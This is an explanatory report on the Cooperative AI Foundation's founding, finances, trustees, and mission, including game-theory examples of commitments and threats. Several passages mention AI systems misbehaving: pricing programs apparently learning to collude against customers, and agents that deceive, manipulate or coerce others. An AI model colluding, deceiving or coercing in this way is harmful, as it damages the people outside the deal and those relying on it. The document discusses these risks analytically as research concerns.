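# The Cooperative AI Foundation: Founding, Funding and Governance

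## What the foundation is and how it came about

The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a British charity that funds research on how artificial intelligence systems can cooperate with each other and with people. It also runs a summer school, a yearly retreat for senior researchers and a fellowship for doctoral students, and its staff do some research of their own. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) proposed the name "cooperative AI" for the field. Seven of the paper's eight authors worked at DeepMind, the AI laboratory owned by Google's parent company. CAIF was founded in 2021 with a promise of $15 million from a Swiss nonprofit now known as Macroscopic Ventures.

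The Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) is a small organisation. In 2024 it employed an average of six people, took in £2,368,177 and spent £1,731,887, according to its *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024* (2024). Its income has been similar in each accounting period since it became a charity. The Charity Commission, the regulator for England and Wales, lists £2.42 million for 2022 and £1.97 million for 2023 in *Financial history COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*. The 2022 figure covers only six months because CAIF moved its year-end from June to December.

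The team has since grown, and in May 2026 the Cooperative AI Foundation's website listed eleven people. They work from home in Britain, Sweden, the Netherlands and France, according to the foundation's job notice *Chief Executive Officer* (2026). The foundation has no premises and shares its registered address in Exeter with Griffin, the accounting firm that audits it.

### What the money buys

Most of CAIF's spending is on grants, which came to £1,028,238 in 2024, or 59 per cent of the total. Staff cost £381,545 and events £249,931, and the small remainder went on consultants and running costs. The largest shares of the grant money went to doctoral fellowships (£278,142), the University of Michigan (£276,001) and the University of Washington (£233,416).

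The Cooperative AI Foundation's public list of grants shows the kind of work such sums fund. At Michigan, Mithun Chakraborty and Michael Wellman are developing ways to measure how cooperative a new AI agent is. At Washington, Max Kleiman-Weiner is studying when self-interested agents come to follow shared norms, and how being able to talk to one another affects this. An earlier grant of £166,370 allowed a new laboratory at Oxford to hire its first postdoctoral researcher.

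The foundation's awards vary considerably in size. It awarded $500,000 each to Carnegie Mellon University and Stanford University, and £10,000 to Akbir Khan at University College London for work on "opponent shaping", in which an agent chooses its moves partly to influence what the other players learn. More recently, it awarded Sophia Hatz of Uppsala University 639,830 Swedish kronor to find ways to measure how well AI systems can coerce.

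In June 2026 CAIF also opened a call for research on the risks that arise when large numbers of AI agents interact, together with Google DeepMind, the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a British public funder. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *$10m Funding Call Launched with Schmidt Sciences, Google DeepMind, and ARIA* lists single grants of up to $1 million. The $10 million is the maximum for the whole partnership, so it does not show the size of CAIF's own budget.

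### What a cooperation problem is

All of this work concerns cooperation problems, which Dafoe and colleagues define as situations where agents could raise their joint welfare but cannot easily do so. The agents may be people, machines, firms or states.

One of their examples is a driver in a car park who is waiting for another car to leave its space and blocking the cars behind, whose drivers are also looking for spaces. The driver in front would let them pass if they could credibly promise not to take the space, and the queue would clear. But strangers in cars have no good way to make such a promise, so they all stay where they are.

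The drivers in that queue have no way to commit themselves, which is a problem even if none of them is spiteful or badly informed. Dafoe and colleagues raise the case in a discussion of self-driving cars, where software will face the same difficulty. The drivers' interests partly agree (everyone gains from a clear lane) and partly clash (two of them may want the same space). Researchers call this a mixed-motive situation, and it recurs in the research CAIF funds. Scheduling a meeting, which the paper also mentions, is normally closer to pure common interest, because people want a time that suits everyone and most of the trouble lies in finding one.

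### Company, trustees, pledge

CAIF is legally both a company and a charity. Companies House, the official register of British companies, lists it as a private company limited by guarantee without share capital (*Company Overview for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)*). Instead of shareholders, such a company has members, who each agree to pay no more than a fixed sum, often £1, if it is wound up with debts. The form suits charities because the organisation can employ people and sign contracts in its own name, while nobody holds a stake in it or draws a dividend. A funder therefore cannot buy CAIF, and could influence it only through people on the board or the terms on which it gives money.

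The board consists of trustees, who are legally responsible for running the charity. They may delegate work to staff but remain answerable for it. Because CAIF is a charitable company, its trustees are also its directors and have duties under both charity law and company law. They are volunteers, and in 2024 none of them received pay or expenses. CAIF's website also names advisers, mostly university and industry researchers, who may well influence what CAIF does but do not have the trustees' powers or legal duties.

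How much CAIF can spend, and for how long, depends on whether the $15 million is an endowment or a pledge. An endowment is capital that a charity holds and invests so that it can live on the returns. A pledge is a promise to give money over time, and the recipient has only what the donor has paid so far. An endowment of $15 million earning 4 per cent would yield $600,000 a year more or less indefinitely. CAIF would need about £43 million in investments to cover its 2024 spending from returns at that rate. A pledge of $15 million can pay for much more in any one year, but it runs out, and the charity then depends on the donor's willingness to renew it or on finding other donors.

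In May 2026, the Cooperative AI Foundation's website described a $15 million "philanthropic commitment" and, further down the page, grants to be made from a "philanthropic endowment". Its accounts strongly suggest that the money was a pledge rather than an endowment. In them, the foundation reported securing $3.0 million in 2024 as one instalment of a four-year, $11.4 million commitment from Macroscopic Ventures. It kept its reserves in cash and made no investments to generate income. The Charity Commission's figures also show no endowment income for any year from 2022 to 2024.

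### How it came about

The main steps were these:

- On 15 December 2020 Allan Dafoe, then at the University of Oxford, and seven co-authors completed the current draft of *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* for a workshop at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference.
- On 4 May 2021 Dafoe and five others announced the foundation in a commentary in *Nature*, for which the University of Waterloo gives the full list of authors.
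- On 30 June 2021 CAIF came into existence as a company.
- On 12 December 2022 the Charity Commission registered it as a charity, a date preserved in the Charity Commission's *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*.
- On 15 May 2025 Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, took over from Dafoe as chair of the trustees.
- In October 2026 Brigit Goebelbecker of the UK AI Security Institute was due to start as CAIF's first chief executive, as Fernández Ashman (2026), in *CAIF Appoints First CEO*, had announced the month before.

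The idea is older than the list suggests, since Dafoe and colleagues date their first draft to August 2019. The foundation, usually described as "founded in 2021", took shape in three stages. In May 2021 there was a funder, a plan and a group of willing people, but no organisation. On its web page from that time, the Cooperative AI Foundation called itself "a forthcoming charitable entity" and named five "prospective" trustees. Eight weeks later there was a company, which became a registered charity more than seventeen months after that.

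CAIF was already active before it registered as a charity. Its list of grants gives 2021 as the starting year for the projects at Carnegie Mellon and Oxford, and its online seminars began in January 2022. Companies House's *Filing history for COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION (13485176)* lists a statement of the company's objects on 28 November 2022, resolutions on 6 December and new articles of association, the company's rulebook, on 7 December. The Charity Commission registered CAIF on 12 December. This sequence suggests that CAIF revised its rules to qualify, though the filings give no reasons.

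Until 2026, a managing director and a research director jointly led CAIF's staff. In the job notice for a chief executive, the trustees asked for someone who could broaden the sources of funding, and they allowed that even CAIF's "foundational understanding of what cooperative AI means" might have to change.

### What the public record can show

Different kinds of evidence about CAIF are useful for different things. Research papers set out ideas, so *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* argues for a research agenda but doesn't explain who proposed a charity or what persuaded the funder to back it.

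The May 2021 page shows whom the founders wanted as trustees, and other records confirm that all five took their seats. Open Charities' *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, a summary of the register, dates the appointments of Dafoe and Hadfield to the day of incorporation, and the 2024 accounts include the other three among the trustees. For the chief executive, the public evidence is still the September 2026 notice, which was written before the job began and so can't confirm that the appointee took up the post. CAIF's website needs particular care because much of it is undated. The May 2026 copy still described the organisation, then almost five years old, as "a new charitable entity".

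Filings at Companies House and the Charity Commission are the best evidence for when the company began, which rules bind it, and who joined or left the board. They record legal facts to the day, including that CAIF dropped "Ltd" from its name eight days after incorporation, but they can omit the reasons for these decisions.

The audited accounts are the best source on CAIF's finances, but Griffin, the auditor, gave an opinion only on the financial statements. It read the trustees' report at the front of the document only for material inconsistencies or misstatements. The £249,931 spent on events is therefore an audited figure. The same document also reports that 74 per cent of summer-school participants felt more motivated to work in the field, which is a result from CAIF's own survey.

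CAIF reports that it awarded £657,000 in new grants in 2024, but its accounts for that year show grants of £1,028,238. The larger figure includes the doctoral fellowships and payments to training programmes such as MATS. Excluding those and two very small items leaves £678,818 in grants to three universities, which is close to the figure for new awards. Exchange rates might explain the remaining difference, because CAIF makes many of its awards in dollars.

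CAIF's accounts also come out months after the year they cover. Hadfield signed the 2024 accounts at the end of July 2025. CAIF has since filed accounts for 2025, according to a company-data page titled *COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, so the 2024 figures are no longer the latest.

CAIF's reports on its own results fall somewhere between announcements and accounts, because they describe things that have happened but CAIF chooses what to count. When the first such report came out, Cecilia Elena Tilli, who oversees research and grants at CAIF, acknowledged in *Introducing CAIF's Impact Report* (Tilli, 2025) that many of the funded projects had not finished. The report therefore dealt mainly with activities and the reasons for expecting them to do good.

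Some of the most useful documents about CAIF are private, including the minutes of its directors' meetings, the records of trustees' votes and the grant agreement with Macroscopic Ventures. British companies must keep such minutes but need not file them. Outsiders can find out who was on the board on a given day and how much money CAIF received that year, but not what conditions came with the money or whether a trustee employed by an AI company or by the funder stepped aside from a particular decision. The Charity Commission lists a policy on trustees' conflicts of interest among those CAIF has adopted, but how the trustees have applied it would be in the minutes.

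## The 2020 paper and the 2021 Nature article that led to the foundation

Four of CAIF's five founding trustees helped organise the NeurIPS workshop that accompanied *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*. Three of them co-wrote the *Nature* article that announced the foundation less than five months later.

### Who wrote the paper

Allan Dafoe, the first author, worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which was then part of the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford. Edward Hughes, Yoram Bachrach, Tantum Collins, Kevin McKee, Joel Leibo and Thore Graepel listed DeepMind as their only affiliation. Kate Larson listed both DeepMind and the University of Waterloo in Canada.

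Both institutions had some claim to the paper. It was mostly DeepMind's, but its lead author worked at a university. GovAI counted it among its own publications in its annual report for 2020 and noted that Collins was a GovAI affiliate as well as a DeepMind employee, but another GovAI page lists it as a "DeepMind Report". In their acknowledgements, Dafoe and colleagues thank DeepMind's multi-agent team for feedback and three other DeepMind staff for support, and they name no outside funder.

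Dafoe told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had informally advised DeepMind's co-founders Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg before he joined the company in 2021. He didn't say when the advising began, but the paper's acknowledgements list Legg among the people who gave comments. They also list Gillian Hadfield and Eric Horvitz, who soon became CAIF trustees.

### Why AI research had concentrated on conflict

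The best-known AI successes in games before 2020 were in chess, Go, StarCraft and two-player poker. These are all zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is the other's loss.

The mathematics of two-player games of this kind is unusually simple. Each player can choose the strategy whose worst possible result is as good as it can be. This guarantees the player a minimum result whatever the opponent does, and if both players do it, neither can gain by changing strategy. A computer can find such strategies efficiently with linear programming, a standard technique. If the game has several solutions, one player's strategy from any solution works with the other player's strategy from any other, so the two don't need to agree on which solution to use. Cooperation seldom has this property. For example, traffic can keep to either side of the road, but a driver who has learned to keep left will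 do badly among drivers who have learned to keep right.

Dafoe and colleagues think this tractability may explain why pure conflict received so much attention. To measure this, they sorted papers about multi-agent problems using keywords such as "chess" and "social dilemma", and counted how often different fields cited each group. In machine learning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), around 10 to 15 per cent of citations to multi-agent work went to papers on pure conflict, compared with 2 per cent in economics and 4 per cent in other multi-agent research. Keywords are a crude way to sort papers, and Dafoe and colleagues call the result a rough proxy. It is decent evidence that machine learning focused more on pure conflict than the other fields did, but it can't show how much useful research on cooperation was not done.

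They also argue that pure conflict is rare among possible games. There are 144 distinct games in which two players have two choices each and only their rankings of the four possible outcomes matter. In the overwhelming majority, the players have some interest in common. Adding a third player makes pure conflict rarer still, because two of the three can usually gain by joining forces against the other. However, a count of possible games is weak evidence of how often each one comes up in life, and they only state their belief that pure conflict is fairly rare there too.

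Researchers had studied cooperation before. The paper credits Sarit Kraus, a computer scientist at Bar-Ilan University, with arguing in 1997 that researchers should study agents whose interests partly conflict. It also cites recent AI work on Hanabi, a card game in which all the players win or lose together, and on Diplomacy, a board game of shifting alliances. Research on poker had produced a method that later improved results in games with mixed motives. The authors' case for a new field was therefore a "bet" that people working on separate parts of the problem would make more progress with a shared vocabulary and more contact with social scientists and biologists. They thought an early start would help because AI systems, once in wide use, could establish poor conventions that are hard to change.

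### How far interests overlap

Dafoe and colleagues place cooperation problems on a scale from pure common interest, where whatever benefits one agent benefits the others, to pure conflict, where cooperation is impossible. Most situations, like the car-park queue described earlier, lie between the two. The authors want more research on these situations because trust, deception and broken promises matter in them.

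The scale also separates cooperative AI from AI alignment, the effort to make an AI system pursue what its user intends. In the paper's terms, alignment is a "vertical" problem between a human in charge and a machine that ought to serve them. If alignment succeeds, the two have the same interests. Cooperative AI is mainly about "horizontal" problems between several parties whose preferences all count, and it takes those preferences as given. Two perfectly aligned assistants representing opposite sides of a business deal would still have to bargain, and either might have reason to mislead the other.

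This distinction is important for a foundation with limited money because it identifies work that alignment research could leave undone even if it succeeded. Better cooperation also doesn't remove the need for alignment, since an AI system with bad aims could be very good at striking deals.

### Four groups of abilities

The longest part of the paper covers what agents need in order to cooperate: understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. It uses small games to show why each one matters.

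**Understanding** covers predicting what other agents will do, often by learning what they want or believe. In the paper's example, two researchers are each choosing a problem to work on. One strongly prefers a particular problem, while the other is happy with either as long as they work together. If both choose the preferred problem, each gets a payoff of 1. If the flexible researcher guesses wrong and chooses the other problem, she gets 0 and her colleague gets 0.5. With these payoffs, she should choose her colleague's preferred problem only if she thinks there is more than about a 52 per cent chance that her colleague will choose it. They can therefore miss the best outcome for both because she doesn't know which problem her colleague prefers.

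**Communication** helps when knowing each other's preferences isn't enough. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but one who hunts it alone does much worse than one who hunts a hare. If one says "stag" and the other believes it, the listener's best reply is to hunt the stag too, which gives the speaker a reason to keep their word. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and each wants the other to swerve. Talk is less useful there because a driver who hears "I'm going straight" may pretend not to have heard.

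**Commitment** means being able to make promises or threats that others have reason to believe. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma. In the paper's version, each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both betray. If only one betrays, the betrayer gets 1.5 and the other gets −0.5. Each player does better by betraying, whatever the other does, and more information doesn't change that. But suppose one player can bind herself to cooperate if and only if the other does. The other player then gets 1 by cooperating and 0 by betraying, so both cooperate.

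American states are trying something similar with the National Popular Vote Interstate Compact. Each member state promises to give its electoral votes to the winner of the national popular vote, but only if enough other states make the same promise.

**Institutions** are the rules, norms and organisations that shape how agents deal with one another. The paper's examples include file-sharing networks, where users may at first refuse to share with people who give nothing back. The network's designers can later turn that habit into a formal rule by slowing service for users who don't contribute.

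Improving these abilities can sometimes reduce cooperation. Suppose two people know exactly how many rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma they will play, each knows that the other knows, and so on through enough layers. They can then reason backwards from the final round, where betrayal has no later consequences, and conclude that they should betray each other from the start. Players who know less about what the other knows may keep cooperating.

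### The harms the authors foresaw

Cooperation can hurt people who are not part of it. Dafoe and colleagues mention criminals who use online reputation systems to trade with strangers, and pricing software that may learn to keep prices high without any explicit agreement between firms. The skills needed for cooperation are also useful for coercion. An agent that can make a believable promise can probably make a believable threat, and learning to spot lies may involve learning to tell them. Researchers cannot simply remove coercion, because some cooperation depends on it. A contract, for example, works partly because a court can punish whoever breaks it.

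They hypothesize that large and widely shared gains in cooperative ability tend to make the world better off, for three reasons. First, people who cooperate benefit directly, while harm to outsiders is a side effect that may well be smaller. Second, gains in coercive skill tend to cancel out when everyone has them, much as two chess players who both train hard end up about level, whereas gains in cooperation add up. Third, larger cooperative structures have tended to outcompete smaller ones, both in biology (from single cells to animals) and in human history (from tribes to cities to states).

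The argument about cancelling out depends heavily on the improvements being "widely shared". If one company or government gets much better at making threats while its rivals do not, the effects don't cancel out. The historical argument is weaker, because a form of society can spread without making its members' lives better. Dafoe himself told 80,000 Hours that the typical person's health and welfare probably fell for a long time after the agricultural revolution.

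The authors present the hypothesis as a starting point and ask which abilities favour cooperation over coercion. They suggest legal contracts as one candidate, since every party must consent to a contract but anyone can make a threat alone. CAIF later made this question part of its funding policy.

### The workshop

Some of the paper's authors began sending a statement of aims to possible co-organisers on 4 June 2020. The workshop took place online on 12 December as part of NeurIPS. Its nine organisers were four of the paper's authors (Dafoe, Graepel, Larson and Bachrach) and Hadfield, Horvitz, Kraus, Vincent Conitzer and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. The paper's other four authors helped review submissions.

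In *Cooperative AI*, Graepel, Amodei and colleagues (2020) invited papers on subjects from negotiation and team formation to markets and trust. Dafoe and Graepel began the event with a half-hour talk on the open problems. The current draft of their paper is dated three days later, so they were evidently still revising it.

The invited speakers came from several fields. Hadfield, a law professor then at the University of Toronto, spoke about the norms and rules that cooperation relies on. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, distinguished playing a game well from designing a better one, and the paper cites his conjecture that design is harder and more important. Kraus, the roboticist Peter Stone and William Isaac of DeepMind gave the other keynotes.

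The programme, which the Cooperative AI Foundation (2020) keeps on its website, lists twenty accepted papers and four spotlight talks. Several are about teaching a machine what one person wants, which is closer to alignment than to bargaining between parties. The paper separates these two fields more sharply than the programme did. Max Kleiman-Weiner, whose work at the University of Washington CAIF now funds, co-wrote one of the spotlight papers.

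DeepMind, the Partnership on AI and the Knowledge 4 All Foundation, a British machine-learning charity, sponsored the workshop. CAIF's future funder was not a sponsor.

### The Nature article

"Cooperative AI: machines must learn to find common ground" appeared in Nature on 4 May 2021 and is four pages long. Dafoe, Bachrach, Larson and Graepel, who had also co-written the longer 2020 paper, wrote it with Hadfield and Horvitz. Of these four, only Bachrach and Graepel had listed DeepMind as their sole affiliation in the 2020 paper.

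The article begins with AI assistants and recommendation algorithms, which interact with billions of people a day but understand little about them, according to the summary in the University of Waterloo's *Kate Larson and her colleagues publish commentary in Nature* (2021). The authors warn that as such systems spread to roads, financial markets and security, those that deal badly with people could seriously damage personal and social relationships. Rohin, in *Alignment Newsletter*, a weekly digest of alignment research, took the main point to be that researchers should build systems that help people and machines act together for mutual benefit, instead of concentrating on systems that act alone.

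The authors also say that cooperative intelligence (roughly, skill at bringing about cooperation) is unlikely to emerge as a by-product of other AI research. The case for a charity devoted to the field depends on something like this being true. If better general-purpose AI also brought better cooperation, grants for cooperation research would mostly pay for progress that would have happened anyway. The 2020 paper's citation counts measure what researchers had studied, so they don't show whether cooperative intelligence would appear without special effort.

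The article also announced the foundation. On its web page from that time, the foundation described the $15 million as an "initial philanthropic commitment".

### From authors to trustees and advisers

The table compares the people behind the paper, the workshop and the article with the five trustees named in 2021 and the trustees and advisers listed on CAIF's website in May 2026.

| Person | 2020 paper | Workshop organiser | *Nature* article | Role at CAIF |
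|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Founding trustee |
| Thore Graepel | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trustee from October 2025 |
| Kate Larson | Yes | Yes | Yes | Adviser |
| Yoram Bachrach | Yes | Yes | Yes | None listed |
| Gillian Hadfield | No | Yes | Yes | Founding trustee |
| Eric Horvitz | No | Yes | Yes | Founding trustee |
| Dario Amodei | No | Yes | No | Founding trustee, off the board by May 2026 |
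| Vincent Conitzer | No | Yes | No | Adviser |
| Sarit Kraus | No | Yes | No | None listed |
| Edward Hughes | Yes | No | No | Adviser |
| Joel Leibo | Yes | No | No | Adviser |
| Tantum Collins | Yes | No | No | None listed |
| Kevin McKee | Yes | No | No | None listed |
| Ruairi Donnelly | No | No | No | Founding trustee, off the board by May 2026 |

The first board included more people from the workshop than from the paper. Dafoe was the only one of the paper's eight authors among the founding trustees. The other seven worked at DeepMind, and Dafoe moved there himself in 2021, so the board soon had a DeepMind employee.

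Most of the other DeepMind authors with a role at the Cooperative AI Foundation became advisers. Of the seven advisers the foundation named in May 2026, three had co-written the paper and Conitzer had helped to organise the workshop. Natasha Jaques had moderated the workshop's question sessions, and Noam Brown had co-written an accepted paper on Diplomacy. The seventh, Jakob Foerster of Oxford, has no visible connection to the paper or the workshop.

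Graepel's appointment put a second author of the paper on the board, almost five years after it was published. In *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees* (2025), the Cooperative AI Foundation credited him with co-writing "two influential papers that launched cooperative AI as a field". "Launched" somewhat overstates their role, since the 2020 paper itself reviews decades of earlier research, but the authors did give the field its name and an agenda.

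### How the money came in

GovAI says on its web page introducing the paper by Dafoe and colleagues that the paper "resulted in the creation of a $15 million foundation", meaning CAIF, and it repeated the claim in its review of 2021. GovAI had some reason to present the paper's influence favourably, because Dafoe had been its founding director, and it did not explain in either place how the research agenda led to a pledge.

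The dates fit GovAI's account, with only twenty weeks between the paper's December draft and the *Nature* article, but they fit other accounts equally well. The funder had agreed to the $15 million by the time the article appeared, so the talks took place earlier, possibly before the workshop. The authors may have written the paper and then found a donor, or they may have had a foundation in mind while writing.

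The funder may also have cared about the subject already. Donnelly, the only founding trustee who had no part in the paper, workshop or article, chaired the board of the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR), a London research group that studies conflict and cooperation involving advanced AI. In its annual report, CLR (2021) said that it had begun advising the funder on grants that year and had usually looked into opportunities it heard of through its existing network, so personal contacts probably mattered to the funder's giving in general. But the public documents don't show who introduced the researchers to the funder, which side first suggested a foundation, or how they arrived at $15 million.

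## How the foundation defines cooperative intelligence and its mission

When the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) announced itself in 2021, it gave its mission as supporting research that improves the "cooperative intelligence" of advanced AI. Its funder endorsed that wording when it made its pledge. CAIF uses the term to decide which research to fund, but it has defined the term in more than one way, and some projects qualify under one definition but not another.

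### Joint welfare, skills or methods

Dafoe and colleagues defined cooperative AI as research that helps people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. They wanted to keep this scope technically precise because they feared the name would otherwise gather an "amorphous cloud of meaning" from related terms such as aligned AI and beneficial AI. They did not define "cooperative intelligence", but mostly used it to mean humanity's existing general ability to settle problems as different as personal disputes and arms control.

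On its early mission page, the Cooperative AI Foundation described cooperative intelligence as the "skills required for promoting cooperation between humans, machines, or organisations", adding that researchers had yet to work out fully what those skills are. Its website carried the same sentence, including the caveat, in May 2026.

The charity's legal objects, the purposes it exists to pursue, define cooperative intelligence differently, as "methods for achieving or enhancing cooperation" with AI systems or humans. CAIF adopted this wording in November 2022, and it appears in the Charity Commission's *Governing document*.

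On a plain reading, the three wordings sort research like this:

| Research | Joint welfare (2020 paper) | Skills (website) | Methods (legal objects) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training AI agents to negotiate | Included | Included | Included |
| Using AI to set congestion charges | Included | Doubtful, since a charge is not a skill | Included |
| Making one assistant do what its owner intends | Mostly excluded | Arguably included | Arguably included |
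| Catching pricing programs that secretly collude | Included, as work on the field's downsides | Excluded | Excluded, though the second legal object covers it |

Congestion charging is one of the paper's examples. Dafoe and colleagues distinguish the "individual perspective", in which researchers make one agent better at cooperating, from the "planner perspective", in which they change the rules for a whole population. The website's wording suits the individual perspective because a skill belongs to an agent, whereas a method can be either a skill or a rule.

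CAIF has never applied its own wording very strictly. According to its *Announcements*, its first major grant went to a Carnegie Mellon laboratory for work on game theory suited to autonomous AI agents. Such a theory isn't a skill, though it might help someone teach an agent to cooperate.

Both of CAIF's definitions also omit the paper's distinction between cooperative AI and alignment. Getting an assistant to serve its owner looks like cooperation under either definition, because the assistant is a machine and the owner is a human.

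A more serious gap is that neither definition mentions anyone outside the cooperating group, so the skill of running a cartel would count as cooperative intelligence. CAIF relies on the end of its mission sentence, which specifies who should benefit from the research, to rule out such cases.

### "All of humanity" and public safety

CAIF's wording about who should benefit from its research has changed slightly. In 2021 the research was meant to benefit "all of humanity". The early mission page used "all humanity", and by 2024 CAIF was writing "the benefit of all". Its explanation stayed the same, that some advances may not be good for everyone and that CAIF must consider different perspectives and values.

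"All" has a broader literal meaning, which could include animals or, one day, AI systems with interests of their own. CAIF has not said that it intended this meaning, and since it did not change the explanation, it may have just been shortening a long sentence.

CAIF's first legal object is to advance education and research, with a focus on cooperative intelligence, and to spread the useful results. The second, which matters more, is to protect the public's safety and health by promoting the "use, development and regulation of AI systems" in safe ways. It doesn't mention cooperation, so its wording would allow CAIF to pay for research on the safety of a single chatbot, or for work on AI regulation in general. CAIF's mission is therefore much narrower than its legal objects, and the trustees could widen its work without amending those objects.

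In their report for 2024, the trustees of the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that all five of the year's goals contributed directly to one of its two objects, education and research. The goals only "lay the foundations" for the other object, public safety, by building up a field that can contribute to it.

### How CAIF chooses what to support

CAIF judges a possible area of research by its importance, neglectedness and tractability, criteria it takes from other philanthropic organisations. An area is important if work on it would contribute significantly to the cooperative intelligence of advanced AI for the benefit of all, neglected if nobody else would do the work anyway, and tractable if research can make progress on it. CAIF also says it tries to leave room for curiosity and luck, because it is hard to predict which research will matter.

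These tests can favour different work than a university department would. A theorem might impress specialists but do little to make AI systems more cooperative. CAIF also sees less reason to fund a group if several are racing to solve the same problem, since it will probably be solved without CAIF's help. It wants improvements over the next 10 to 20 years or longer that would have been unlikely without its support. That horizon now looks long, given that CAIF's 2026 notice for a chief executive described how it expected advanced agents to enter society much sooner than it once had.

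The importance test has an obvious weakness. It asks how much a project contributes to cooperative intelligence, which CAIF acknowledges nobody has fully defined.

A further condition came from a March 2022 seminar by Jesse Clifton, then a research analyst at CAIF and a researcher at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and Sammy Martin, a doctoral student at King's College London. They argued that CAIF should concentrate on skills that reliably raise social welfare and avoid those that are dangerously "dual-use", meaning useful for harm as well as good. They called this "differential progress on cooperative intelligence", according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Directions in Cooperative AI* (2022).

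CAIF adopted the idea of differential progress. Its early mission page doesn't mention it, but the May 2026 website has a passage on it that mentions "a recent seminar", so CAIF probably wrote the passage in 2022. CAIF wants capabilities that increase social welfare "in a wide range of environments" to advance faster than those that also help agents deceive, manipulate or disempower others. This is in effect another, stricter definition of cooperative intelligence. It would exclude skill at running a cartel, because a cartel harms its customers, who are also part of society.

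### A promise and a threat

The ability to make binding commitments shows why CAIF needs this condition. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with different payoffs from the earlier one, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it gets 0 and the other gets 5. Without binding commitments, they end up with 1 each.

The first agent can raise both agents' payoffs from 1 to 3 by committing to cooperate if and only if the second does. The commitment must be binding, because otherwise the first agent could wait for the second to cooperate and then defect for a payoff of 5.

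The same power works differently in a game of threats. A target holds 10, and a threatener starts with nothing. The threatener demands 4 and threatens to do 6 in damage if the target refuses. The threatener would lose 1 by carrying out the threat.

| Situation | Threatener | Target | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody can commit, and the target refuses | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| The threatener commits, and the target pays | 4 | 6 | 10 |
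| The threatener commits, but the target has already bound itself to refuse | −1 | 4 | 3 |

Without commitment, the threat is not credible. The target knows that once it has refused, the threatener would lose 1 and gain nothing by doing the damage. If the threatener has committed to doing the damage, the target can pay and keep 6 or refuse and keep 4, so it pays. It would pay any demand below 6, the size of the damage. The payment transfers 4 to the threatener and creates no new value.

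The last row is the dangerous one. Committing in advance to refuse is a good defence if the threatener can see the commitment in time, because the threat is then pointless. If the threatener can't see it, both sides' commitments take effect and 7 of the original 10 is lost. A few targets committing to refuse would not deter threateners either. If half of all targets have done so and the threatener can't tell which, it still gains 1.5 per threat on average, while the average total falls from 10 to 6.5. Threats stop being worthwhile only when more than four in five targets have committed to refuse.

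Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) discuss the same problem with real cases in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*. The Soviet Union built an automated system, often called Dead Hand, to guarantee a nuclear launch if its leaders were incapacitated. Automation made the threat believable but left little chance of calling off a launch made in error. They also warn of a "commitment race", in which several parties make commitments that turn out to be incompatible.

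Differential progress would mean finding a form of commitment that helps in the first game but not in the second. Contracts, which Dafoe and colleagues suggest, would do this. Both agents in the Prisoner's Dilemma would sign one, since each would get 3 instead of 1, but no target would sign a contract that cut its holdings from 10 to 6. Dafoe and colleagues also suggest "cheap talk", messages that bind nobody, because an agent can ignore messages that don't help it.

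Hammond and colleagues favour reputation, which would require some way of identifying each AI agent across its dealings. An agent could still build a reputation for carrying out threats, but it would have to accept a loss each time (1, in the example) and escape punishment afterwards. They acknowledge that researchers generally can't fully separate the good uses from the bad.

### Objections to the mission

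The complaint that the definition of cooperative intelligence is vague is the easiest to document, because the Cooperative AI Foundation (CAIF) makes it too. *Understanding and Evaluating Cooperation-Relevant Capabilities*, CAIF's guide for grant applicants, gives high priority to proposals for defining and measuring the relevant abilities. It also distinguishes what a system can do from what it tends to do. The definition on CAIF's website covers only skills, so an agent that could cooperate very well but never chose to would still count as cooperatively intelligent.

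Dafoe and colleagues offer a fair defence of starting without a finished definition: artificial intelligence is also a field named after something its researchers hope to build. The lack of a definition is a bigger problem for a funder than for a field, because a funder has to say whether its grants worked, and CAIF has no agreed measure of the cooperative intelligence it exists to improve.

A second complaint is that cooperation among some can be collusion against others. The 2020 paper gives examples such as students sharing exam answers and firms agreeing on prices. There is now evidence that software can collude too. Hammond and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations, many of which began to use adaptive pricing programs in 2017. Margins rose by 28 per cent where two stations using the programs competed only with each other, and by 9 per cent across all markets with some competition.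 Hammond and colleagues think the programs had learned to collude.

In its strategy for 2024, the Cooperative AI Foundation (2024) said it aimed to "understand and control cooperation", choosing "control" over "encourage" because cooperation between AI systems is sometimes undesirable. This wording works well as a guide to research because it makes collusion a subject for CAIF to study, but it does not settle who decides which cooperation is undesirable. Price-fixing is easy to judge. It is harder to judge a group of small countries whose AI negotiators bargain as a bloc against a large one, and "the benefit of all" gives no rule for doing so.

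Another concern is dual use. *Three things that confused me as a beginner*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, says its writer first thought the list of cooperative abilities "sounds dangerous" and still considers them potentially dangerous. It argues that others are developing these abilities anyway, so the field should study them as they emerge and try to steer them. This is a reasonable case for research on measurement and safeguards, but a poor one for building stronger abilities, because if others will build them regardless, CAIF does not need to fund that work.

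CAIF's own reply is differential progress. The worked example suggests that this is at least sometimes possible, but doesn't show how often. In its guide for applicants, CAIF asks for research on how far the beneficial abilities can be developed separately from the harmful ones, so its main safeguard depends on a question that it is still paying people to investigate. It is at least examining the harmful side directly, and scheduled a seminar for November 2026, with two of its own staff as speakers, on how well AI agents can persuade, deceive and coerce one another.

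### The turn towards multi-agent risks

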